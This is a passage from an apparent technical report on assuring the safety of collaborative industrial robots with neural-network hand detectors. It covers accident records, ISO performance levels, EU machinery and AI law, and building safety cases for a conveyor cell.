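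The reviewers coded no features concerning software, so the study can't show how many injuries involved a learned component. Claims varied between 29 and 90 a year, with an average of 54, so five extra injuries a year from new vision systems would be hard to detect in the totals. Suresh and colleagues recommend that injury reports include the robot's model number. For a robot with a learned component, investigators would also need the software version and the sensor data from the seconds before the accident, because a later update may have changed the network.

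National records of severe accidents show a different mix of injuries. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot-related accidents in reports to OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, between 2015 and 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The 23 accidents with mobile robots mostly caused leg and foot fractures. The finger injuries are a good reason for the allowance that Svarny and colleagues added beyond the detected body points.

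Deaths are rarer still. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health identified 41 robot-related worker deaths between 1992 and 2017, according to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of them. In 78%, a robot struck the worker, often during maintenance. A simulation whose operator only sorts parts leaves out this maintenance work.

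Even counting cases takes judgement, because a search for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* returns records of both a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024 and one who died of natural causes. Detailed investigations of single accidents are more informative than such lists. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019) describe American investigations that cover newer types of robot. They warn that robots working close to people in warehouses or on construction sites may pose different hazards from caged robots in factories.

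### The man with the box

On 7 November 2023, a robot killed a man at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The first reports suggested a perception failure. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) cited a Yonhap news agency report that the machine had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes of peppers it was stacking. The AI Incident Database's *Man crushed to death by robot* (2023) includes an article whose headline gives the same explanation.

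Police rejected it within two days. In an Associated Press report, published in The Star as *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the local police station said the robot "wasn't an advanced, artificial intelligence-powered robot" but a machine that picks up boxes and puts them on pallets. A second officer, speaking anonymously, said security video showed the man near the robot with a box in his hands. This had probably triggered the robot's box-detecting sensors. The arm then pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

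Police said early on that human error was more likely than a fault in the machine, but they were still investigating possible defects and poor design. The account of the trigger comes from one unnamed officer. Even so, these early statements make the accident a bad example of a neural network mistaking a person for an object.

If the officer was right, the sensor detected a box that was really there, and an offline test would have scored that output as correct. The danger would then have come from what the machine did next, with a person standing behind the box.

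"Human error" is also a doubtful description. The man worked for a company that installs robots, and he was at the plant to check the robot's sensors. Holding a box in front of a sensor is an obvious way to check it, although police did not say he was doing this. If a robot is powered on and can reach the person checking it, it is safe only as long as that person never makes a mistake.

Other deaths followed a similar course.

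| Place | What the worker was doing | What started the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser factory, Western Australia | Had entered the fenced area while the robot had power | Worker accidentally activated a light sensor |
| Packing plant, South Korea, 2023 | Checking the robot's sensors | Probably the box in his hands |
| Vehicle-industry plant, Japan, 2025 | Leaning between a transfer robot and a welding fixture to check the equipment | Not recorded |

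In the Australian case, described in WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), the factory had added a gate to the fence after the robot went into service, and left a gap that people could squeeze through without setting off any safety device. Shizuoka Labour Bureau's official list of fatal accidents, *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), records the Japanese victim as a temporary agency worker. Temporary workers also appear often in the Ohio claims, where 98 of the injured worked in manufacturing but were employed by staffing agencies.

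These three deaths were chosen because they resemble each other, so they can't show how common such accidents are, and none of the records describes a collaborative application with a learned component. But they show that the accidental start in Huck's simulation, where a worker's elbow pressed a button, has real counterparts. They also suggest that any simulated operator's list of actions should include inspecting a sensor, squeezing past a barrier, and leaning in to look while the robot has power.

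An accident like the Korean one could happen in the conveyor cell even if both networks' outputs were correct. An operator holding a carton in front of the body may hide both hands from the camera. The hand detector then correctly detects no visible hand, and the object classifier correctly identifies a carton within the arm's reach, so both networks would pass an offline test on that image. Whether the arm reaches for the carton depends on how the controller uses the two outputs. A closed-loop test would reveal the problem only if it included an operator holding a carton in that position.

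## The evidence that standards and law require

If the police account of the Korean accident is right, the sensor worked correctly and the machine still killed the man who was checking it. Standards and law determine who must rule out such accidents in advance and what evidence they need. For a collaborative application, the robot maker, the integrator who builds the complete cell, an outside assessor and the employer all have a part in this.

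The robot's maker follows ISO 10218-1, which treats the robot as partly completed machinery because an arm on its own has no gripper, workpiece or task (ISO, 2025). In the EU, the maker delivers it with a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists both among the Machinery Regulation's annexes. The integrator follows ISO 10218-2 and usually counts as the manufacturer of the finished machine, and so has to assess its risks, compile the technical documentation and sign the declaration of conformity.

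An independent assessor, which EU law calls a notified body, has to check this documentation before the sale for certain products, but not for most machines. The employer has to use the cell as the instructions describe, assess the risks to the people who work there, and train them.

This division works well for a laser scanner, because its maker can state what it detects and under which conditions. It is harder to apply to a learned hand detector. The supplier knows the network and its training images, the integrator knows the belt and the lighting, and the employer knows how people reach across the belt in practice. Someone has to combine this knowledge before the cell starts work, and in the EU that is normally the integrator.

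### What ISO 10218 requires of the whole cell

ISO regards only the application as collaborative, so the manufacturer of a robot arm cannot supply evidence that a cell is safe for people to share with the robot. The manufacturer can supply functions that make sharing possible, such as a monitored speed limit. According to ISO, the safety functions for a collaborative task can come from the robot, a separate protective device, or both.

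The standard therefore requires evidence about the complete installation. Part 1 includes a binding method for measuring stopping time and distance, and the integrator has to check that the finished cell stops in time. If the cell uses a laser scanner, the integrator can push a test object into the protective field and watch whether the arm stops. This is a closed-loop test, and a few repetitions are informative because the scanner has a specified detection capability. If it reliably detects a dark cylinder of the stated diameter at the edge of its field, it will also detect a leg there.

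No single test object can represent every hand. A network that detects a blue glove in the morning may miss a grey one in the afternoon, so a successful stop for one gloved hand shows little about other gloves or other lighting. The standard's approach of validating the whole cell suits a learned component, but the usual acceptance test covers far too few cases.

The required reliability depends on the safety function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the ISO robotics committee, explains that the 2011 edition required the same performance level, PL d, for practically all safety functions. The new Part 2 sets a default level for each function. The default is PL c for an emergency stop, and PL d for both a protective stop, which a safety device triggers, and the function that limits the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. A designer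 can depart from a default only after a more extensive risk assessment.

Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. Class I covers very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their safety functions usually need only PL b. Nearly all industrial arms are in Class II. If the hand detector in the conveyor cell triggers a protective stop, it is part of a safety function whose default requirement is PL d.

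### What a performance level counts

ISO 13849-1, the standard on safety-related control systems, grades safety functions from a to e by how often they fail dangerously. A failure is dangerous if it would prevent the function from working when needed.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1.1 years |
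| b | 3 to 10 | 11 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 years |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 years |

The rate applies to the whole chain from the sensor through the controller to the brakes. If these three have rates of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 per million hours, the total is 0.8, which is within level d. If the integrator replaces the sensor with one that has a rate of 0.6, the total rises to 1.1 and the function drops to level c.

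Engineers calculate these rates from the hardware. They look up how long each part lasts on average before it fails dangerously, then account for whether a second channel can take over, how many faults the system detects by itself, and whether one cause could disable both channels. A single part that fails dangerously once in 100 years has a rate of 1.14 failures per million hours, which just misses level d. A second channel and automatic fault detection can bring the rate down far enough.

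Software does not wear out, so the calculation includes no failure rate for it. Developers instead have to follow a strict process of writing a specification, programming according to fixed rules, reviewing the code and testing every requirement. This works for a rule such as "brake if the measured distance is less than 1.19 m", because a tester can check the code with distances on either side of the limit. But nobody can write down which combinations of pixels are hands, so the process does not work for "find every hand".

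When a network misses a hand, nothing has broken and the code has run as written. The miss therefore adds nothing to the calculated failure rate, and the detector's camera and computer could meet level d by that calculation however often the network misses hands. In the earlier example, a detector with a 1% miss rate and independent errors produced a dangerous run of misses once in every 28 hours with a hand in view. That is about 36,000 per million hours, while level d allows one. Even if a hand were moving into the arm's path in only one of a thousand such runs, the rate would be 36 per million hours, which is in the range of level a.

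A second channel that runs the same network protects the operator only against hardware faults.

Defenders of performance levels can point out that the failure rate is a sensible target whatever causes the failures, and Thumm and colleagues applied it to their network's errors. Their calculation uses the right quantity, but the evidence for it has to come from images and people instead of component data sheets. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm that occurs when nothing is faulty.

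The contents list of ISO 10218-1:2025 has no heading on machine learning. The clauses on safety functions cover performance, fault detection, parameters and communications. ISO's summary of the main changes mentions cybersecurity but not learned components, and the selection of changes to the two parts that IBF Solutions describes doesn't mention learned components either. A learned safety function therefore has to meet general requirements that engineers wrote with other technologies in mind.

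### Documents that try to fill the gap

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have several documents on parts of this problem. ISO/TR 22100-5 covers machine learning in the risk assessment of machinery. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers artificial intelligence and functional safety, and the TS 22440 series is its planned successor. IEC TS 62998 deals with sensors that protect people, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 with the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC TS 4213 with measuring how well a classifier performs. A technical report (TR) contains only information, while a technical specification (TS) can contain requirements but has less standing than a full standard.

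| Document | Status | Component or system tests |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/TR 22100-5 | Report, 2021 | Neither; concerns the machine's risk assessment |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Report, 2024 | Discusses both, requires neither |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In draft in 2025 | Meant to cover both, with requirements |
| IEC TS 62998-1 | Specification, 2019 | Both, for the sensor and the sensor system |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Report, 2021 | Mainly component |
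| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Specification, 2022 | Component |

ISO/TR 22100-5 is least useful for the hand detector, because its scope excludes safety-related sensors and control systems that use machine learning. It suits the object classifier, whose mistakes an integrator can treat as another source of unexpected arm movements.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether existing functional-safety standards are enough, whether additional methods can make up for what they lack, or whether no known method can. It also distinguishes a network that carries out a safety function, such as a hand detector that triggers braking, from one that an ordinary safety function supervises, such as a learned policy behind a runtime check. Because it is a report, however, it does not give assessors a criterion for passing a system.

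The two documents on neural networks and classifiers standardise offline testing. TS 4213 explains how to calculate and report measures such as the confusion matrix, which the probabilistic proofs need as input. TR 24029-1 surveys ways to find out how much a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. The search for faint patches that confuse the laptop robot's screw detector is a test of this kind. Both documents can make test results easier to compare, but neither gives a method for calculating how many errors a particular robot cell can tolerate.

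IEC TS 62998-1 comes closest to what an integrator of the conveyor cell needs. *AI-Driven Safety Systems* (Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a specification for designing and integrating sensors that protect people, for cases that no specific standard covers. It concentrates on systematic capability, meaning how well the design avoids errors built in from the start, which is the right category for a network that overlooks grey gloves. But its subject is sensing, and like the other five documents, it doesn't cover how an operator reacts when the arm fails to slow down.

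### European machinery law until January 2027

Standards are voluntary, but in the EU they have a legal effect once the European Commission lists them as harmonised. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Both parts of EN ISO 10218:2025, the European version, gained this status on 7 September 2026, when *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) was published. The decision also lists a new edition of EN ISO 13855, which covers how far a safeguard must be from a hazard, given how people approach it.

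The presumption of conformity applies only to what a standard covers. An integrator who follows ISO 10218-2 can rely on the presumption for the emergency stop or the stopping distance, but needs separate evidence that a network detects hands reliably enough, because the standard doesn't provide a method for showing this.

The listing also gives EN ISO 10218:2025 legal effect for only four and a half months. It falls under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces on 20 January 2027, and the European Commission repeals the whole list on that date. To have the same effect afterwards, the standard needs a new listing under the Regulation.

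### Learned safety functions under the new Machinery Regulation

The new Regulation is the first EU machinery law to name machine learning. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises the six categories that require outside assessment. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. A copy of the summary on the legislation tracker Parltrack also shows the last category, machinery with such systems built in. A company selling a camera that detects hands using machine learning would come under the component category, and an integrator who develops a detector for one cell would come under the machinery category.

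For machinery with a built-in system, the Regulation limits the compulsory assessment to that system. The notified body has to examine the hand detector but not necessarily the belt, the gripper or the operator's task. This is a weakness for closed-loop assurance, because the detector's tolerable error depends on all three. The integrator remains responsible for the rest of the cell, but no outside body is required to check it.

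The Regulation's health and safety requirements also prohibit a control system with self-evolving behaviour from making the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The system must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep these data for a year. A log of safety software versions must remain available for five years. These records would provide some of the information missing from the Ohio injury claims. However, their legal purpose is to let authorities check conformity, so an injured worker has no automatic right to see them.

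Lawyers and engineers can disagree about whether "self-evolving" covers only components that keep learning during operation, like the one in the ARENA demonstrator, or also networks that finished training before delivery. Cristal Standards (2025), a blog on technical standards, argues for the broader reading because the behaviour comes from learning in either case. The blog has no legal authority, but its reading fits the safety problem better. A network with fixed parameters can fail to detect a glove just as easily as one that is still learning, and testers can't list its errors in advance either. However, an ordinary reader would hardly describe a network that never changes as evolving.

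On the narrow reading, the supplier of a fixed hand detector could avoid the compulsory outside assessment. An integrator who wants to comply under either reading should plan for the assessment.

The Regulation treats anyone who substantially modifies a machine as its manufacturer, and digital changes count. An employer who retrains the hand detector on photographs of the factory's own gloves could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties if the original manufacturer had not planned for the change and it created new risks that call for further protection. If the manufacturer did plan for continued learning, the original risk assessment must cover what the system may learn.

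The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) asked the European standards bodies for provisions on machine-learned safety functions, and specifically mentioned robots for collaborative applications. The first deadline was 20 January 2026, and follow-up work is due in 2034. In August 2026, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, reported that no harmonised standards on AI were available yet under the Regulation.

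### How the AI Act treats machinery

The EU's AI Act originally placed its own requirements on high-risk AI in machines, in addition to those of machinery law. On 27 July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. The official text is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

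The requirements are supposed to return through machinery law. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission has to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and serious incident reporting. Until machinery standards on AI exist, manufacturers can gain a presumption of conformity by following harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

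DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomes the change on behalf of the digital industry. The association estimates that avoiding a double assessment saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece, objects that AI safety components in machines now have no equivalent rules of their own until 2028. It gives the example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a worker, leaving no record of why.

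The objection is partly right. The Machinery Regulation has no detailed rules on training data, for example, and a notified body that assesses a hand detector in 2027 will have little to measure it against. But the Regulation does include the recording requirement for self-evolving systems. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028, so keeping machinery on the original list would not have brought it under those rules any earlier. The larger uncertainty is what the Commission will write in its acts, and EUROGIP also expects the practical effect to depend on their content.

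The amended AI Act also clarifies that an AI system used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The hand detector is a safety component. The object classifier in the conveyor cell normally would not be one, provided that an independent scanner stops the arm. Faroni and colleagues' network for choosing the next box would not be one either.

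A safety component counts as high-risk only if it also belongs to a product that needs an outside assessment. The dispute over "self-evolving" therefore also affects which components must meet the high-risk requirements due in 2028. If a fixed hand detector does not need an outside assessment under machinery law, it may not have to meet those requirements either.

Much of what the AI Act requires concerns the component. For instance, training, validation and test data must meet quality criteria, which is a requirement for good offline evidence. The Omnibus also allows for closed-loop evidence. In its recitals, the Council of the EU (2026) explains that member states may allow tests of such systems under real-world conditions to check whether they meet the AI Act's requirements. A state that does so must set up a framework with safeguards for the people involved. A developer could then observe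 a detector among working operators before it goes on sale, but no manufacturer has to run such a test.

### The United States

American law has no equivalent of the EU's declaration of conformity for machines. The main duty lies with employers, who must keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots. Manufacturers and integrators follow a voluntary standard, ANSI R15.06, which adopts ISO 10218. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) reported in February that a version of R15.06 based on the new edition of ISO 10218 was due later that year.

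No machinery law therefore requires an American factory to get an outside assessment before it installs a learned hand detector, though a buyer can demand one in the contract. If somebody is injured, the employer may have to explain why the detector was good enough, and evidence that meets the European requirements would help.

### Whether anyone has certified a learned person detector

It is hard to find a public document in which a certifier awards a performance level to a learned person detector for an industrial robot. Such a certificate may exist unpublished, since certifiers rarely publish their test data and some agreements are confidential. Neither Svarny and colleagues nor Thumm and colleagues claim such a certificate for their camera systems.

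In another prototype, Di Paco and colleagues combined a UR3e collaborative robot with a lathe. A neural network finds the operators in camera images, and antennas locate radio tags in their work clothes. A program with fixed rules then decides whether to raise an alarm or stop the machines. The researchers acknowledge that determining the system's performance level is difficult.

The safeguards against hardware faults are conventional and sensible. The machines stop if a signal from the AI module breaks off or if its two output channels disagree, which protects the operator if a cable breaks. But if the cameras and the tags both fail to detect the operator, both channels wrongly signal that the area is clear.

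Di Paco and colleagues are too optimistic in expecting that combining cameras and tags will reduce both missed hazards and false alarms, because the machine must either stop or continue when the two disagree. Suppose each misses 1% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 2% of safe situations, independently of the other. If the machine stops when either detects a hazard, it misses only 0.01% of hazards, but false alarms rise to about 4% of safe situations. If it stops only when both detect one, false alarms fall to 0.04%, but it misses about 2% of hazards.

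| Rule for stopping | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports a hazard | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Both sensors report a hazard | 1.99% | 0.04% |

For a safety function, the first rule is clearly better, but it nearly doubles the false alarms of a single sensor. The 0.01% miss rate also depends on the two sensors failing independently, and one of them will always miss an operator who isn't wearing the tagged overalls.

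What the learned system permits also matters. If it only adds stops to a machine whose conventional safeguards are already sufficient, the safety claim does not depend on its performance level. In this prototype, however, the robot's collaborative mode, in which people share its workspace, is available only when the AI supervision is active, so an assessor would have good reason to treat the supervision as a safety function.

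A buyer should check what the certificate advertised for a camera with AI covers. It might apply only to the electronics, or to a distance measurement that involves no learning, while the network just identifies parts. For the conveyor cell, a useful certificate would state the version of the network, the lighting and clothing covered, the maximum number of consecutive images in which the network can miss a hand, and the tests that support this limit. The integrator would still have to show that the arm stops in time after that many misses, and that the lighting and the operators' clothing at this belt match those the certificate covers.

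## Building a safety case around the collaborative task

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe in a stated setting. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the conveyor cell, an integrator may have a certificate for the hand detector, a measured stopping time and thousands of simulation results, but must still explain why these make the cell safe. A team that starts from the evidence it already has may leave out the claims it can't support. Adigun and colleagues start from the goals of the collaborative task instead.

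### From a goal to a measurable requirement

*Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* models the conveyor cell in RiskML, a diagram language for modelling risks that its inventors first applied to choosing open-source software. The elements below come from that model.

| Element | Meaning | In the conveyor cell |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | something a stakeholder wants | contact does not happen |
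| Situation | circumstances in which a risk exists | close interaction |
| Indicator | a sign that the situation exists | person and robot are in the shared space |
| Event | a change that can harm a goal | insufficient distance |
| Condition | a measurable test for the event | distance is less than the current safety zone |
| Domain feature | a property of the workplace that affects the learned component | illuminance, speed of the person (0 to 2 m/s) |

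While the operator and the arm interact closely, the distance between them may become too small, which would defeat the goal of avoiding contact. Avoiding contact contributes to successful collaboration, which contributes to trust. A separate part of the model covers learning during operation, where the network may learn badly from the operator.

Domain features, such as illuminance and camera position, extend the original language. Varying them gives a tester images of scenes that could occur, whereas altering pixels at random may produce an image that no camera in the cell could record. The tester can also describe a failure in terms that an engineer can act on.

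The claims follow mechanically from the model. The cell meets its goal of avoiding contact if the risk from insufficient distance is acceptable during close interaction. The developer tests this by falsification, varying the domain features to search for closed-loop simulations where the distance falls below the safety zone.

### A faster belt and a darker room

Adigun and colleagues built a prototype with CoppeliaSim, a robot simulator. One hazard appeared when the belt speed rose from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s. The objects and the arm moved faster, which enlarged the safety zone around the arm. The arm also fell out of sync with the objects, and the last object dropped off the end of the belt. The operator's left hand was very close to the arm and partly hidden from the camera.

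An engineer could have calculated the larger safety zone on paper. The mistimed arm and the half-hidden hand are harder to foresee because they depend on how the belt, the arm and the operator move together. An offline test of the detector would probably have missed the hazard, since testers don't normally vary the belt speed when collecting photographs. Retraining the network would help only with the part of the hand that is still in view, so limiting the belt speed or adding a second camera would probably work better.

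To find out which conditions cause violations, the developer labels each simulation as compliant or non-compliant and trains a decision tree on the results. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of simple questions, such as whether the illuminance is below 100 lux. In the example from Adigun and colleagues, simulations below 100 lux were very likely to violate the distance requirement, so the engineer can set a minimum light level for the workplace and install brighter lamps. Above 100 lux, only particular combinations of features made violations more likely. For these, Adigun and colleagues suggest retraining the network on images generated from the same combinations.

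A lighting rule protects the operator only while the lamps work. The cell therefore also needs a light sensor that stops the arm when the light falls below a threshold. That threshold should be somewhat above 100 lux, in case the real camera performs worse in dim light than the simulated one.

The likelihoods in such a tree are easy to misread because the search looks for violations. Suppose it runs 60% of its simulations in the dark, where 90% violate the requirement, and the rest in bright light, where 2% do. The overall violation rate is 55%. If the factory is dark for 0.5% of working time, the same two rates give an overall rate of 2.4%. To estimate risk, a developer has to weight the simulations by how often each condition occurs in the factory.

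Adigun and colleagues demonstrated the middle of the process, from simulation to rule, in one simulated cell. They did not report whether better lighting or a retrained network reduced the violations. *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* lists use in real workplaces as future work. Extracting the requirements from standards was still a research topic.

### Requirements on the system and on the network

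Researchers at the University of York have published more complete methods for building safety cases, though not specifically for collaborative applications. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system. Engineers using it describe where and how the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios, and define safe operation. They then derive requirements, justify the design, look for failures the design introduces, plan for operation outside the intended setting, and verify the result.

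To find hazardous scenarios, the engineers compare the real state of the surroundings with what the system has registered, then consider each action the system could take. The analysis for the conveyor cell follows.

| Hand in the arm's path | Hand registered | Arm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | stops | safe, unless the arm traps the hand |
| Yes | Yes | continues | collision |
| Yes | No | continues | collision |
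| No | Yes | stops | needless stop |
| No | No | continues | safe |

Both collisions belong to the same hazardous scenario, in which a hand is in the arm's path and the arm keeps moving. Hawkins and colleagues define the scenario without saying what the system has detected, because a detection error is only one possible cause. This makes the method suitable for accidents like the one in South Korea, where the sensor may have worked correctly. They also count needless stops as potentially hazardous. For example, a self-driving car that brakes for a cyclist who isn't there may be hit from behind.

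The description of the setting has to be detailed enough to include whatever affects safety. For a robot in an office, it has to distinguish translucent walls and doors from opaque ones, because some sensors can't detect translucent ones. In the conveyor cell, it would have to distinguish hands in grey gloves from other hands if the detector has trouble with grey gloves. Every added detail multiplies the combinations to analyse, so the engineers have to justify where they stop adding detail.

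*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), describes six stages for assuring a single learned component: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements and assumes they are correct. If the hazard analysis overlooked an operator who leans over the belt, a flawless AMLAS safety case for the detector would not reveal the omission.

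Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, show how to turn a hazard into requirements for a network, with the example of a car that must obey stop signs. From the car's speed, its brakes and the number of images it records, engineers work out that the network must detect a sign within 80 m in 95% of images. False detections must stay below 1% per image, and the position must be correct to within 1.2 m. The researchers then turn these requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, the same kind of score that Humeniuk and Reid used for their box detectors.

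That last step is weak because a detector can meet the target and still miss too many signs. One that finds 92% of the signs and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of about 0.92, but it misses 8% of the signs instead of the permitted 5%. Paterson and colleagues require developers to show that the chosen score satisfies the original requirements, and they list how to define precise metrics as an open question. A rate per image also doesn't limit consecutive misses, so a hand detector needs a separate limit on those.

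For the conveyor cell, the calculation could start from a target of at most one dangerous contact per million hours. At 200 reaches an hour, that is one in 200 million reaches. The separation distance of 1.97 m already allows for three missed images in a row. If one in 1,000 longer runs of misses ends in dangerous contact, because the arm is usually elsewhere or the operator pulls back, longer runs may occur in at most one reach in 200,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 600,000 independent recorded reaches without such a run.

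If contact follows one in 100 longer runs instead, the developer needs six million reaches. The requirement on the network therefore depends on how the arm and the operator move, which only closed-loop evidence can establish. Once the requirement is set, the developer can test much of it offline. The calculation doesn't allow for other causes of injury, so a real requirement would have to be stricter.

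Paterson and colleagues suggest that developers can also check the requirement itself by simulating a system whose component obeys it. In the conveyor cell, the developer could replace the network with a program that misses the hand in exactly three images at the worst possible moment. If the simulated arm still hits the operator, the requirement is too weak, and no amount of testing the real network against it would make the cell safe.

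Paterson and colleagues list applications of AMLAS in healthcare, road vehicles and aerospace, including a system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis and one that detects wildfires from satellite images. None of the listed applications involves a robot arm working next to a person. SACE contains short examples of a mobile robot that shares an office with staff, which are closer but are only illustrations. York's CSI:Cobot project produced several kinds of evidence that a safety case for a collaborative application would need.

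The 2025 version of AMLAS has separate steps for recording the assumptions behind deployment and for checking the hardware the network will run on. Version 1.1 of SACE, published in July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage.

### A safety case for the conveyor cell

The top claim for the conveyor cell is that the operator and the arm can sort objects together without an unacceptable risk of injury. It applies to a stated setting, for example one trained operator, three types of glove, lighting of at least 300 lux, a belt speed of at most 0.3 m/s and one version of the network. Six other claims support the top claim.

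| Claim | Suitable evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found the relevant hazards | hazard analysis, accident records, simulated searches, observation of similar work | a near miss of a kind that nobody listed |
| The detector finds hands soon enough | offline tests on video from every permitted combination of gloves and lighting | runs of more than three misses in over one reach in 200,000 |
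| The arm stops in time after a detection | tests at full speed with the heaviest object, verification of the controller | a reaction time above 0.1 s or a braking time above 0.3 s |
| Operators stay within the assumed behaviour | trials, observation over several weeks, barriers against other approaches | a hand that moves faster than 1.6 m/s or reaches in from an unexpected side |
| The simulation is accurate enough for its use | matched photographs, repeated runs in the real cell | later stops or different misses in the real cell |
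| The other claims remain true after changes | version records, rules for retesting, monitoring | new gloves or software that nobody assessed |

*Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes several established methods for hazard analysis. In a hazard and operability study, experts go through each function and ask what would happen if it acted too much, too little or too late. System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, examines how the parts control each other. It can reveal hazards that arise even when every function works as specified, such as an arm picking up a carton while somebody is holding it. The analysis should also cover programming and maintenance, since many of the recorded deaths happened during such work.

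Gleirscher and colleagues warn that such analyses are only as good as the experts who carry them out. Simulated searches and accident records therefore complement the analyses well.

The detection claim requires offline tests. A simulated or physical cell could hardly produce 600,000 reaches for each new version of the network, but a developer can run every version on the same recordings. The recordings must include the situations that the closed loop produces. Offline tests on matched real and simulated images also support the claim about the simulation.

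The claims depend on each other. If observation shows that operators reach at 2.0 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s, a separation distance that allows for three missed images in a row has to grow from 1.97 m to 2.25 m. If the cell has no room for that, the detector can be allowed to miss only one or two, and the offline results have to be rescored against the stricter limit. A safety case that lists its evidence without these connections would not show that the new reach speed had weakened the claim about the detector.

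If no practical test can support the detection claim, it is better to change the cell than to weaken the claim. Hawkins and colleagues note in AMLAS that a redundant component without machine learning can reduce the performance required of the learned one. For example, a laser scanner could stop the arm before contact regardless of the network's output, so the network would only have to slow the arm earlier to avoid abrupt stops. *The Safety of Autonomy*, a York overview, says the old rule of eliminating or mitigating single points of failure still applies to autonomous systems, and a cell that relies on one camera breaks that rule.

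### Needless stops and the purpose of the cell

An arm that never moves while a person is nearby would avoid most collisions, but it would not support the top claim, because the person and the arm could not sort objects together. *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* notes that fast robot movements can create safety zones so large that they hinder collaboration. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, many manufacturers say that the standards give too little guidance and examples of good practice are lacking. Companies therefore go back to using barriers or having people and robots work at different times.

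Needless stops can also make the cell more dangerous. An operator who has to restart the arm every few minutes may cover a sensor, wedge down a reset button or stand where the camera doesn't detect them. The original safety calculation then no longer applies, even though the detector and the brakes still work. Workplaces will vary in how many stops people tolerate before doing this, so the developer should measure it during trials.

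The false detection limit from the stop-sign example, 1% per image, would be far too high for this cell. At ten images a second, with independent errors, the arm would stop about every ten seconds. Requiring a detection in two consecutive images would reduce this to about once every 17 minutes, though the real improvement would probably be smaller, since false alarms can come in bursts too. The extra 0.1 s would also add 0.26 m to the separation distance. To keep needless stops to one an hour with a single-image rule, the detector could raise a false alarm in no more than one of every 36,000 images.

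The safety case should therefore include a limit on needless stops, with evidence from normal production. Frequent restarts within a second or two of a stop would suggest that the operator no longer checks why the arm halted. In the RiskML model, a developer could add "needless stop" as an event that harms the goal of successful collaboration, so that the search covers needless stops as well as collisions.

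### When the network or the workplace changes

A safety case describes the cell at one point in time. SACE covers only the work before deployment, although engineers are expected to consider later operation. Paterson and colleagues add two kinds of monitoring. One checks whether the component meets its requirements during use and switches to a safer mode if it doesn't. The other looks for changes in the workplace or organisation that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. When AMLAS was applied to prostate cancer diagnosis, deployment revealed a hazard the designers had not identified: the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue.

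Monitoring a hand detector is difficult because the system has no record of the hands it misses. A light beam at the operator's edge of the belt could help. It can't track a hand, but it records when one crosses, so the monitor can check how soon the detector reports it. The dangerous runs of misses are too rare to monitor directly. At 1,600 reaches per shift, a detector that just meets the requirement would average one every 125 shifts. Short detection delays are more frequent and can serve as an early warning.

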